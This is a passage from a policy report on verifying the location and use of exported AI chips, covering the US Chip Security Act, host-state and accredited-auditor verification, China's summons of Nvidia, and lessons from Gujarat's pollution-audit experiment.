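| Audit sites | Nobody named |
| Report a missing chip | Whoever the final rule names, if it creates the duty |
| Supply data on locations and users | Companies throughout the supply chain, when Commerce asks |
| Keep a central record | Commerce, if it chooses |
| Check a chip's location independently | Commerce, if it chooses |
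| Punish violations | Commerce, with the Justice Department for crimes |

Commerce would therefore write the rules and be the relying party, with an option to become the verifier. It probably does not plan to use that option on a large scale. The Congressional Budget Office, using information from BIS, estimated that the Act would require ten extra staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers rule-writing, licensing, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but not running landmark servers. Companies would presumably do most of the checking, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an obvious candidate.

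Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". If an operator can predict an audit, it can bring chips back for the day, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones. The text neither requires nor forbids surprise visits, so Commerce could add them in its rule.

### Where the bill stands

The Act is not yet law. Its supporters are relying on getting it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate's version of the NDAA stalled on 14 July 2026, when a vote to limit debate on taking it up went 50 to 46 in favour, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. It stalled because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's price, not because of the chip measures, as *Tech* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website,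 explains. By then, senior senators planned to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the NDAA.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support seems to have removed the last obstacle in Congress to including them in the defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the final lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. As of 4 December, the text of the defence package was expected within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it.

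Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act is relevant to who controls Commerce. It would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block export licences for other advanced chips. The third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

### Who should see the data

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want the government to know where exported chips are, but they differ on how much it should know. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (quoted in Faisal). A system that did only this could send Commerce a country name and a pass or fail for each chip. Rehman goes further and argues that the central record of locations and users should be compulsory, because it would help enforcement now and could help to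 verify an international treaty later.

The treaty argument has some merit, since nobody can reconstruct years of shipments later. But a rival would not trust a record that one government compiled in secret from companies under its own jurisdiction. To be useful in a treaty, the record would need entries that the other side could check, such as signed receipts or serial numbers that inspectors could compare with the chips on site.

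Sharing data with Washington could also benefit buyers. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export rules and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June text keeps part of this idea. Commerce would have to recommend any changes that would allow more flexibility on where tracked chips can go, though it would not have to make those changes.

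The industry's public objections have mostly been about feasibility and cost. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Security is a better argument against a central record. A complete list of the world's advanced AI chips, with their addresses and users, would be one of the most valuable targets for a foreign intelligence service. It would also hold every large cloud company's commercial secrets in one place, and some countries' laws forbid such data from leaving their territory.

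The June text takes some account of this. Commerce must propose how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws, and must prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops the later, stronger mechanisms. The Act also adopts the confidentiality rules of the 2018 export-control law, which keep most licensing information from the public but allow the Secretary to release it in the national interest. Congressional committees and other enforcement agencies can also obtain this information. The text sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep the record.

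Having the landmark operator keep the raw timings and send Commerce only the failed checks would answer most of these objections. But investigators often need old data about chips that looked fine at the time. As a compromise, the operator could keep the raw data and Commerce could obtain it for a particular investigation, much as police obtain phone records.

### A department that also promotes exports

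The argument from trust depends on the government wanting to find diverted chips, but the Commerce Department also promotes exports. Its International Trade Administration helps American companies sell abroad, and a 2025 executive order directed the department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI systems, including chips. BIS is separate from the International Trade Administration, but both answer to the same Secretary. A finding that a large foreign customer had diverted its chips could embarrass the officials who had promoted the sale.

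Since 2025 the government has also had a direct financial interest in chip sales to China. That August, President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales there of the H20 and the MI308, in return for export licences. The companies had designed these chips to fall within earlier US limits. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not issued a regulation to implement the arrangement. When Trump agreed in December to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, the government's share rose to 25%.

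Both deals were legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law forbids charging for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration avoided this problem by putting a 25% import tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new licensing rules required chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, so the tariff could apply when they arrived there.

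The arrangement probably brings in very little from Nvidia now. According to Faisal, Washington still considers H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chips under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there last quarter, but from less advanced chips.

This conflict of interest is easy to exaggerate. Even $10 billion of H200 sales would yield the federal government $2.5 billion, or about 0.05% of its annual revenue. The government also collects no tariff on smuggled chips, so it has a financial reason to catch smugglers. The conflict is sharper for licensed customers. If an approved Chinese company passed its H200s to the military, reporting it would end a source of revenue and discredit a deal the president had personally announced. A location check would not help, because the chips would already be in China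 legally. The department that licensed the sale would have to investigate who was using them, and so would be reviewing its own decision.

Political loyalty may matter more than revenue. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump phoned Jensen Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep another export bill, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence package.

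Senators have begun to ask whether this closeness has affected enforcement. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in December 2026 that there was "an appearance, I emphasize an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing its controls on advanced chips. He has offered no specific evidence that the department knowingly let chips reach China (Hanson, 2026, *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*). The Senate Banking Committee has nevertheless authorised a subpoena in case Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, does not appear at a hearing on 17 December.

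The dispute shows one advantage of government verification, since elected politicians can summon the person in charge and demand an explanation under oath. But this oversight is slow, with senators asking about enforcement after the smuggling has happened. They also have no independent record of what the Commerce Department knew. If an outside body held a copy of every failed check, Congress could compare the failures with what the department did about them.

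### Location data and licences as trade leverage

Even an honest verifier could use its position for other purposes. The US government has already bargained with export controls. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it lifted the restrictions as part of a trade deal. That November, under another deal with China, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies already on it. A later administration could bargain with verification too, for instance by failing a country's data centres during a tariff dispute.

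Little in the Chip Security Act would prevent this. The Secretary can add any country to the destinations of concern and set stricter checks for particular regions and companies in light of "foreign policy objectives". Customers would find it hard to challenge a decision they thought unfair, because the Act adopts a provision of the 2018 law that exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

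Verification through location data alone would probably add little to the exporting government's leverage. The United States can already threaten to withhold the next generation of chips from a country without knowing where the current ones are. The data would make the threat more precise by showing which companies depended most on American chips and how much capacity they had. Operating licences would add far more leverage. A country can manage for a while without new chips, but if its existing ones need a new licence from Washington every month, it could lose most of its computing power within weeks.

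The kill-switch clause is therefore the Act's most important safeguard for foreign buyers, even though it only limits how officials may interpret the Act. The Act's other checks would be reports and notices to Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would go further by letting Congress block some sales. That power could stop an administration from approving chips for China in exchange for money, but not from withholding chips, or favourable verdicts, from Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates to win a trade concession.

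CSET's proposal to have a certified third party run the landmark servers would help more, because officials would then have to overrule a recorded verdict instead of writing their own. Congress could limit Commerce's use of location data to enforcing export controls and give foreign customers a right of appeal to someone outside the department. The June text contains neither provision. Both would still be American laws, which a later Congress could repeal without giving foreign buyers a say.

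## The case for the country where the chips run

A foreign company that distrusts both Nvidia and the US Commerce Department might prefer checks by its own government. The host state (the country where the chips run) can send inspectors into a data centre without another country's permission. Its courts can also hear an appeal against a wrong verdict. Under the Chip Security Act, a foreign buyer would have little chance of an appeal in the United States.

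How well verification by the host state works depends mostly on whose rule it is checking. A host state checking its own rule both verifies the evidence and relies on it, so no other government has to believe the result. If the rule is American, the host state would be policing a foreign law whose purpose it may not share.

### What Europe's AI Office can demand

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a good example of a regulator checking compliance with its own rules. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious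 incidents.

The EU AI Office gained its powers to enforce the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model with access to the source code, and require a developer to withdraw a model from the market (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets.

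The office still prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its "first tool of choice", and keeps formal powers in reserve. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

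These powers apply to the companies that provide models. They give the office no direct authority over a data centre that only rents out GPUs, and they don't require anyone to submit signed evidence from a chip.

### Checking a developer's compute figure

Developers calculate their own training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two methods, one of which starts from the hardware:

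C = N × L × H × U.

C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak they reached. For example, 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would cross the EU's threshold in about 29 days if they ran at 40% of that peak. The other method, for typical language models, is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by six times the number of tokens of training text. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

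A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could leave some chips out of N. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests requiring both estimates and comparing them, perhaps with a third based on electricity use. It would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer could also falsify both estimates so that they agree. Erben and colleagues conclude that direct verification would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

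Signed chip evidence could supply part of the formula. Attestation identifies each chip and its model, so a regulator that knew about all the chips could count N and look up H. L and U need a record of use, which Nvidia's attestation report does not contain. H100s have internal counters that track FLOP, memory access and power. Ansari thinks regulators could adapt them for domestic rules where companies cooperate, but considers them weak against cheating, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. They may still be good enough for domestic rules, because a large developer with offices and customers in Europe has a lot to lose from tampering with a counter, and a court can order it to hand over its billing records as a cross-check.

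Cloud companies are another source, since they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Their records are less useful when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm. A developer could also split a training run between several clouds so that no single company sees all of it.

Geography is a bigger obstacle. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever their developers train them, and Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The AI Office would need American cooperation to check a cluster in Texas, just as the US Commerce Department needs Malaysian cooperation to check one in Johor. Other host states therefore control most of the AI Office's potential evidence.

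### Why importing countries resist foreign verifiers

Importing countries have three main worries about a verifier based abroad: whoever holds the keys might be able to shut down their chips, the evidence might reveal sensitive information about their industry or armed forces, and the checks would apply foreign law on their territory.

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) sets out the legal complaint by examining a draft US rule on chip exports that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 before publishing it. The draft would have made licensing stricter for larger purchases. For those purchases, the two authors expected US officials to claim the right to enter foreign data centres, inspect the servers and read their logs. They argue that this would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and leave infrastructure on its soil run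 like an American "enclave". A cloud company would also have to either tell Washington about its customers and lose their trust, or keep quiet and get no chips.

Some American partners have made complaints related to those of Chinese scholars, who have an obvious interest in turning these partners against American controls. In May 2024, when US Treasury officials visited Kuala Lumpur to discuss Iranian oil, Malaysia's home minister told them that his country recognised only United Nations sanctions. In January 2025 two members of the European Commission objected to a US rule, since rescinded, that capped chip exports to some EU countries, and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

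Emirati officials were milder when a group of American researchers visited in late 2024. According to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the officials accepted the security reasons for export controls but were frustrated with how the United States applied them and with the category it had put their country in. The European and Emirati complaints are mostly about access to chips and being treated as suspects. Neither complaint rules out a location check, and both governments might accept one if it made deliveries faster and more predictable.

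### China's summons of Nvidia

China has gone furthest in treating verification features as a threat. On 21 July 2025 its Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have built back doors into chips and devices, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese products. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The United States had lifted a ban on selling the chip there about two weeks earlier.

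The regulator alleged that vulnerabilities and back doors in the H20 posed security risks, and demanded an explanation with supporting documents. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

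The announcement identified no specific flaw in the H20 and relied instead on what Americans had said Nvidia could build and what Congress might make it build. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that a summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law, and that fines under the laws the regulator cited would reach only about 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for a company. The serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

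In the months after the summons, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips. A year later, Nvidia had stopped selling the more powerful H200 to China under licence.

The summons probably explains only part of this. China wants to build up Huawei and its other chip designers, and a security scare helps them. Geopolitechs also notes that Chinese scepticism about the H20 had risen after American officials publicly dismissed it as outdated. Still, the technical worry is reasonable. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the Chinese government can't confirm it while most of the firmware is closed. The German and Emirati governments can't confirm it either, and they have no domestic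 supplier like Huawei to turn to.

### Trackers in the packaging

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had been secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. According to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which relays the report, the devices were usually in the packaging and occasionally inside the servers, which came from makers including Dell and Super Micro. The agencies thought to be involved include BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Dell said it knew of no such government programme, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

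These trackers were separate devices, some as big as a smartphone, and did not involve attestation or a chip's own keys. They also followed particular suspicious shipments. But they made it harder for the United States to persuade importers that it would track chips only by methods it had disclosed. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked had already described American spies hiding surveillance tools in routers before export.

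Secrecy didn't work very well, since smugglers learned to search shipments and remove the trackers. An open location check would be harder to defeat this way, because if an owner disabled it, the chip would stop responding and the verifier would notice.

### Watching a chip and switching it off

China's regulator made a single allegation covering tracking and remote shutdown, but a country could reasonably accept tracking and refuse shutdown. A system that can only observe cannot stop a hospital's computers during a trade dispute. No promise of good behaviour makes a shutdown power equally safe, because the holder could break the promise in a crisis, when the host state would most need its chips. Ansari also distinguishes the two, rating software-based location tracking as needing only engineering work, and remote disablement as needing further research and being politically speculative.

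The harm from observation depends on the data. If Malaysia has already told Washington that a chip is in Johor, a signed reply confirming it reveals almost nothing new. Usage records are much more sensitive, and encryption only partly protects them. G42, the Emirati AI company, told the CSIS researchers that it encrypts data on its Microsoft cloud so that a foreign government could use its own laws to obtain the data but couldn't read it. This protects the content of the work, but a verifier may need to see the usage record itself.

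Military sites are the hardest case. Classified networks are usually not connected to the internet, so their chips could not respond to an outside server, and even the number of chips may be secret. Most host states would probably insist on an exemption. The exporter would then have to rely on the host state's account of those chips or send inspectors with security clearance. Anyone with contacts in the defence ministry could also hide diverted chips at the exempt sites.

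### G42's arrangement in the United Arab Emirates

G42 has proposed that the operator run the monitoring, under rules that both governments help to write. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department agreed in November 2025 to let two companies, one in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. G42 wants to build far more than those chips would allow, so it has strong reasons to seek Washington's trust.

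One of the two parts of G42's plan is the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules for data centres with controlled American chips. In an undated announcement, G42 says it developed the rules in close coordination with the US and Emirati governments and under their guidance. The rules cover physical and electronic access, staff screening, continuous logging, and the separation of controlled equipment from everything else.

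The other part, an assurance framework, would continuously show where each American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised. G42 also wants to use cryptography to track how much computing its controlled clusters do. It hopes other countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, will copy the model.

Much of this is still a plan. G42 announced only its "intent to develop and implement" the assurance framework, and it says it plans to deploy the cryptographic tracking. It describes the Regulated Technology Environment as already developed, but says that advanced American chips "will operate" within it and gives no figure for chips already there.

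The announcement is also vague about who would see the results. It promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live feed of signed evidence to a quarterly meeting. The Commerce Department could run its own verifier if it received the raw evidence, but if it received only G42's summaries, it would have to trust the company being inspected.

The CSIS visit shows that a guided tour can verify little. The researchers saw a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. Company representatives said its security matched American commercial standards, which the researchers found plausible but could not fully verify. The researchers also noted that these standards mainly address privacy and cybercrime, not an attack by a state such as China. The Emirati government paid some of the delegation's travel and accommodation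 costs.

The Emirati government is not a very independent check on G42 either. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies to reassure Washington, but CSIS cites a Bloomberg report that the stakes went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. An Emirati official who found that G42 had diverted a chip would be reporting a company chaired by one of the most powerful people in the country, though this doesn't prove that G42 would hide a diversion.

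### When the host state protects the violator

Other host states have weaker ties to their data-centre companies but still have reasons to ignore violations. Data centres bring investment, and a diverted chip harms the United States rather than the country it left. In China the offender might be the army, and no American licensing office would rely on a Chinese agency to report that a civilian customer had passed its H200s to the military.

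An honest host state can also miss the problem because nobody has broken its laws. Fudan University relays media reports that Megaspeed, a company under US investigation, bought chips through Malaysian subsidiaries, ran them in local data centres and rented out the computing power to customers abroad. Chips used this way never leave Malaysia, so a Malaysian verifier could truthfully report that every one was in place, and an American location check could show the same. Washington would need to know who the customers were, the information cloud companies and their governments least want to share.

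Host states do enforce their own laws. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin. Smuggling such a chip out of Malaysia is now a Malaysian offence, so Malaysian inspectors have their own reason to look for it. The permit rule does not cover chips that stay in the country and serve foreign customers over the internet.

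An exporting government could favour countries that make chip diversion a crime and publish their prosecutions. It would then be relying on those countries to enforce their own laws, which is a more credible commitment than a promise to enforce American law.

### Checks that both sides could accept

The exporter needs to know that the host state can't secretly alter the evidence, and the host state needs to know that nobody abroad can turn off its chips. The main compromises differ in how much each side gives up.

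| Arrangement | What the exporting government sees | Who gains a power to shut down chips | How a dishonest host state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location checks with no power to disable | Each chip's approximate location | Nobody | Blame missing replies on faults or power cuts |
| Servers run by the host state, with foreign audits | Verdicts, and raw evidence for a sample of chips | Nobody | Falsify timings between audits |
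| Monitoring by the operator, as G42 plans | Whatever the operator and governments agree | Nobody new | Let the operator leave chips out of its reports |
| Joint custody of operating-licence keys | Licence requests and the evidence behind them | Either government, if both must sign each renewal | Vouch for a violator's chips when renewing |

The simplest arrangement is to check a chip's location from abroad, which often requires no equipment in the host country. Johor is across a strait from Singapore. If a chip there responds to a server in Singapore within 2 ms, it is within 200 km of the server and so cannot be in China. Malaysia would have to let the messages through but would not have to host an American server. This is harder in a large country, where the nearest foreign server may be too far away to distinguish a permitted site from a forbidden one.

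If the host state runs the servers, it can keep most of the data within its borders. But it also controls the clock, and could record a 20 ms reply as 2 ms to make a distant chip look close. A foreign auditor could catch this by placing a few test chips at distances unknown to the server's staff and checking whether the recorded times fit those distances. The auditor would also need to choose which chips to examine and arrive at short notice, because a host state that knew the sample in advance could prepare those chips.

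Joint key custody works badly for operating licences. If both governments must sign each renewal, either can stop the chips by refusing, so the host state still faces the American shutdown it feared. If one signature is enough, the host state can keep a violator's chips running. A third option is to let chips run indefinitely unless both governments sign an order to stop them. That protects the host state but gives the exporter almost no power to stop the chips, since a government sheltering a violator would not sign. Ansari cites a proposal to require several governments to approve certain training runs, though nobody has implemented a detailed design.

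Joint custody makes more sense for firmware. If chips in Germany accepted only updates signed by both Nvidia and a German agency, the US government could not secretly order Nvidia to disable them through an update. Germany would need people who could read Nvidia's code, and its chips would stay vulnerable to known flaws while those people reviewed each fix.

For most importing partners, location checks without the power to disable chips look like the best starting point. They show where the chips are, which is what export control officials most often need to know, and they leave the host state in charge of its own machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent. As Ansari notes, it works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. If a host state stops cooperating, the exporter can withhold the next shipment and prosecute anyone within reach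 of its courts, but it cannot turn off the chips it has already sold.

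## The case for accredited independent auditors

A chipmaker profits from the customers it would have to report, the US Commerce Department promotes the exports it polices, and a host state may prefer to protect its own data centres. An outside auditor would have less reason than any of them to overlook a missing chip. Under most proposals, a government would accredit (formally approve) private or non-profit bodies, which would either run the servers that locate chips or send inspectors to data centres. The auditor would verify the evidence, and the government would rely on the auditor's findings and keep the power to punish.

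### Who keeps track of each chip

An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity and makes it less clear who should notice when a chip goes missing, since the earlier owners have already sold it and the latest one may be the smuggler.

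CSET recommends making one entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, checking that it is there, and reporting it if it isn't, even after the chip changes hands. It suggests BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties for this role. BIS could open an investigation as soon as a chip failed a check. The designers know their chips' identity keys but often don't know the final buyer. A third party would start without the keys or sales records and would need data from both government and industry.

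The organization that keeps the register of chips does not have to run the equipment that checks their location. CSET wants a certified third party to run both the landmark servers and the reporting servers, which presumably collect the results. Nvidia could then keep the register without also controlling the timing measurements that show whether its customers have moved the chips.

CSET would at first let companies use any location method that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed replies and physical inspections currently qualify. After a trial period, BIS would either require the methods that had worked best or continue to let companies choose. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did, so CSET would use inspectors mainly to follow up leads.

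*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a different rule, which makes the last recorded holder of a diverted chip responsible for the diversion. Random audits, from chip factories to data centres, would check whether the records were accurate. The rule gives every seller a strong reason to make the buyer sign for the chips, but the last holder may be a shell company that has no assets and closes when questioned. A regulator could combine the two ideas by having a central body detect missing chips and using the signed records to identify whom to fine.

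Independent operators can have their own interests. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that US export controls rest on trust instead of verification and that the country must know where its advanced chips go. GeoComply sells location-tracking technology. Such a company gains nothing by hiding a diversion, but it benefits from convincing BIS that its location estimates are accurate, so BIS would need to check them with its own test chips.

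### How export auditors would work

The most developed plan for private inspections comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, written with Onni Aarne, proposes a market of for-profit auditors that would grow with the number of chips exported. It would work like this:

1. BIS makes an audit a condition of certain export licences, or exempts some exports from licensing if the importer uses an approved auditor.
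2. Audit firms apply to BIS for accreditation and submit a plan of how they would detect diversion. Accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV, new specialists and even manufacturers could apply.
3. The importer hires one of the accredited firms and presumably pays its fee.
4. The auditor makes random visits to the data centre, checks that the number of servers matches expectations, and picks a few for closer inspection. It may develop cheaper methods if they work as well.
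5. If the auditor finds evidence of a violation, it reports to BIS, which decides what to do.
6. If the auditor fails to carry out its approved plan, BIS can penalise it.

An auditor that followed its plan and still missed a diversion would probably escape punishment, so much depends on how demanding the plans are. The importer and its suppliers would remain liable under existing law, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. A company that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. Audits would strengthen this system because a supplier that had received a report of missing servers could hardly claim ignorance.

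Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for skilled inspectors, but even at ten times that rate the annual cost would be only 0.05% of the purchase price.

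The 95% is an average, and small sites would fare worse. Suppose that auditors chose sites strictly in proportion to the number of chips there. Over six months they would make 420 visits. The chance of at least one visit to a site holding a share *s* of the chips would be

1 − (1 − *s*)⁴²⁰.

The chance is almost 99% for a site with 10,000 of the million chips, but only 34% for a site with 1,000. A smuggler who knew this would buy through many small data centres, so BIS would need to set a minimum rate of visits for small sites and new customers.

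### Dividing the checks between BIS, exporters and auditors

In a report that IAPS first published in August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald consider which checks BIS, the exporting company and an accredited auditor could each carry out, and rate how effective those checks would be.

| Check | Who could carry it out | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace chips through shipping and sales documents | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low |
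| Inspect the data centre in person | BIS or auditor | High |
| Inspect it by live video | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Demand the return of randomly chosen chips within a day or two | BIS, or an auditor choosing the chips | High |
| Time the chips' replies | Chipmakers run the servers; exporters or users start the checks when BIS asks | High |
| Investigate customers before a sale | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
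| Review whether exporters investigated their customers properly | Auditor | Medium |

The exporter remains responsible for the paperwork and customer checks, which it can do with little extra work because it already holds the information. It does not inspect the data centre, because a finding there would embarrass its own customer. Timed replies are an exception to this separation because the chipmakers would run the servers, so CSET's certified operator is the better choice for that task.

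In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm while inspectors looked at dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors compare everyone present with a list supplied in advance, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and check that the machines work. Serial numbers can be forged, so they suggest confirming them by requesting an attestation from the powered-on chip. This combines a signature that is hard to fake with an inspector's direct knowledge of where the machine is.

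### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The weak point of the IAPS plan is that the importer chooses the auditor. An importer with something to hide would look for a lenient one, and auditors would learn that leniency brings in business. The best evidence on this problem comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

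Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

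These safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors were therefore evidently making up readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

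- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, whom it could not replace.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

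Near the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Misreporting was especially bad for airborne particles, with auditors reporting that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

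Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement probably didn't come just from the new system attracting more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator's penalties.

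Some auditors still misreported. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay alone would not stop a plant from offering a bribe, and auditors subject only to back-checks would still compete for clients by being lenient. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit.

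### How far the result carries over to chips

Gujarat shows the risk of relying on accreditation and the threat of penalties, since its auditors already faced both. The IAPS plan could adopt the experiment's changes fairly easily. Importers could pay a small levy per chip into a central fund, which BIS would use to pay auditors it assigned at random. A second firm or BIS could repeat a fifth of the visits, about 170 a year per million chips.

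Back-checks should be easier to interpret for chips than for pollution. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading can differ from a back-check ten days later. A server with a given serial number is either in the building or not, and the operator should have a record if it was legitimately moved.

Chip diversion is probably much rarer than pollution was in Gujarat, where more than 40% of the readings in the back-checks at ordinary plants exceeded the limit. An auditor could report that every server was in place without visiting and be right for years, so paying for accuracy would reward auditors who skipped inspections. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution, in which the person paying for inspections secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. BIS could do this with the cooperation of a few data centres, by removing some servers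 or replacing them with dummies before a visit.

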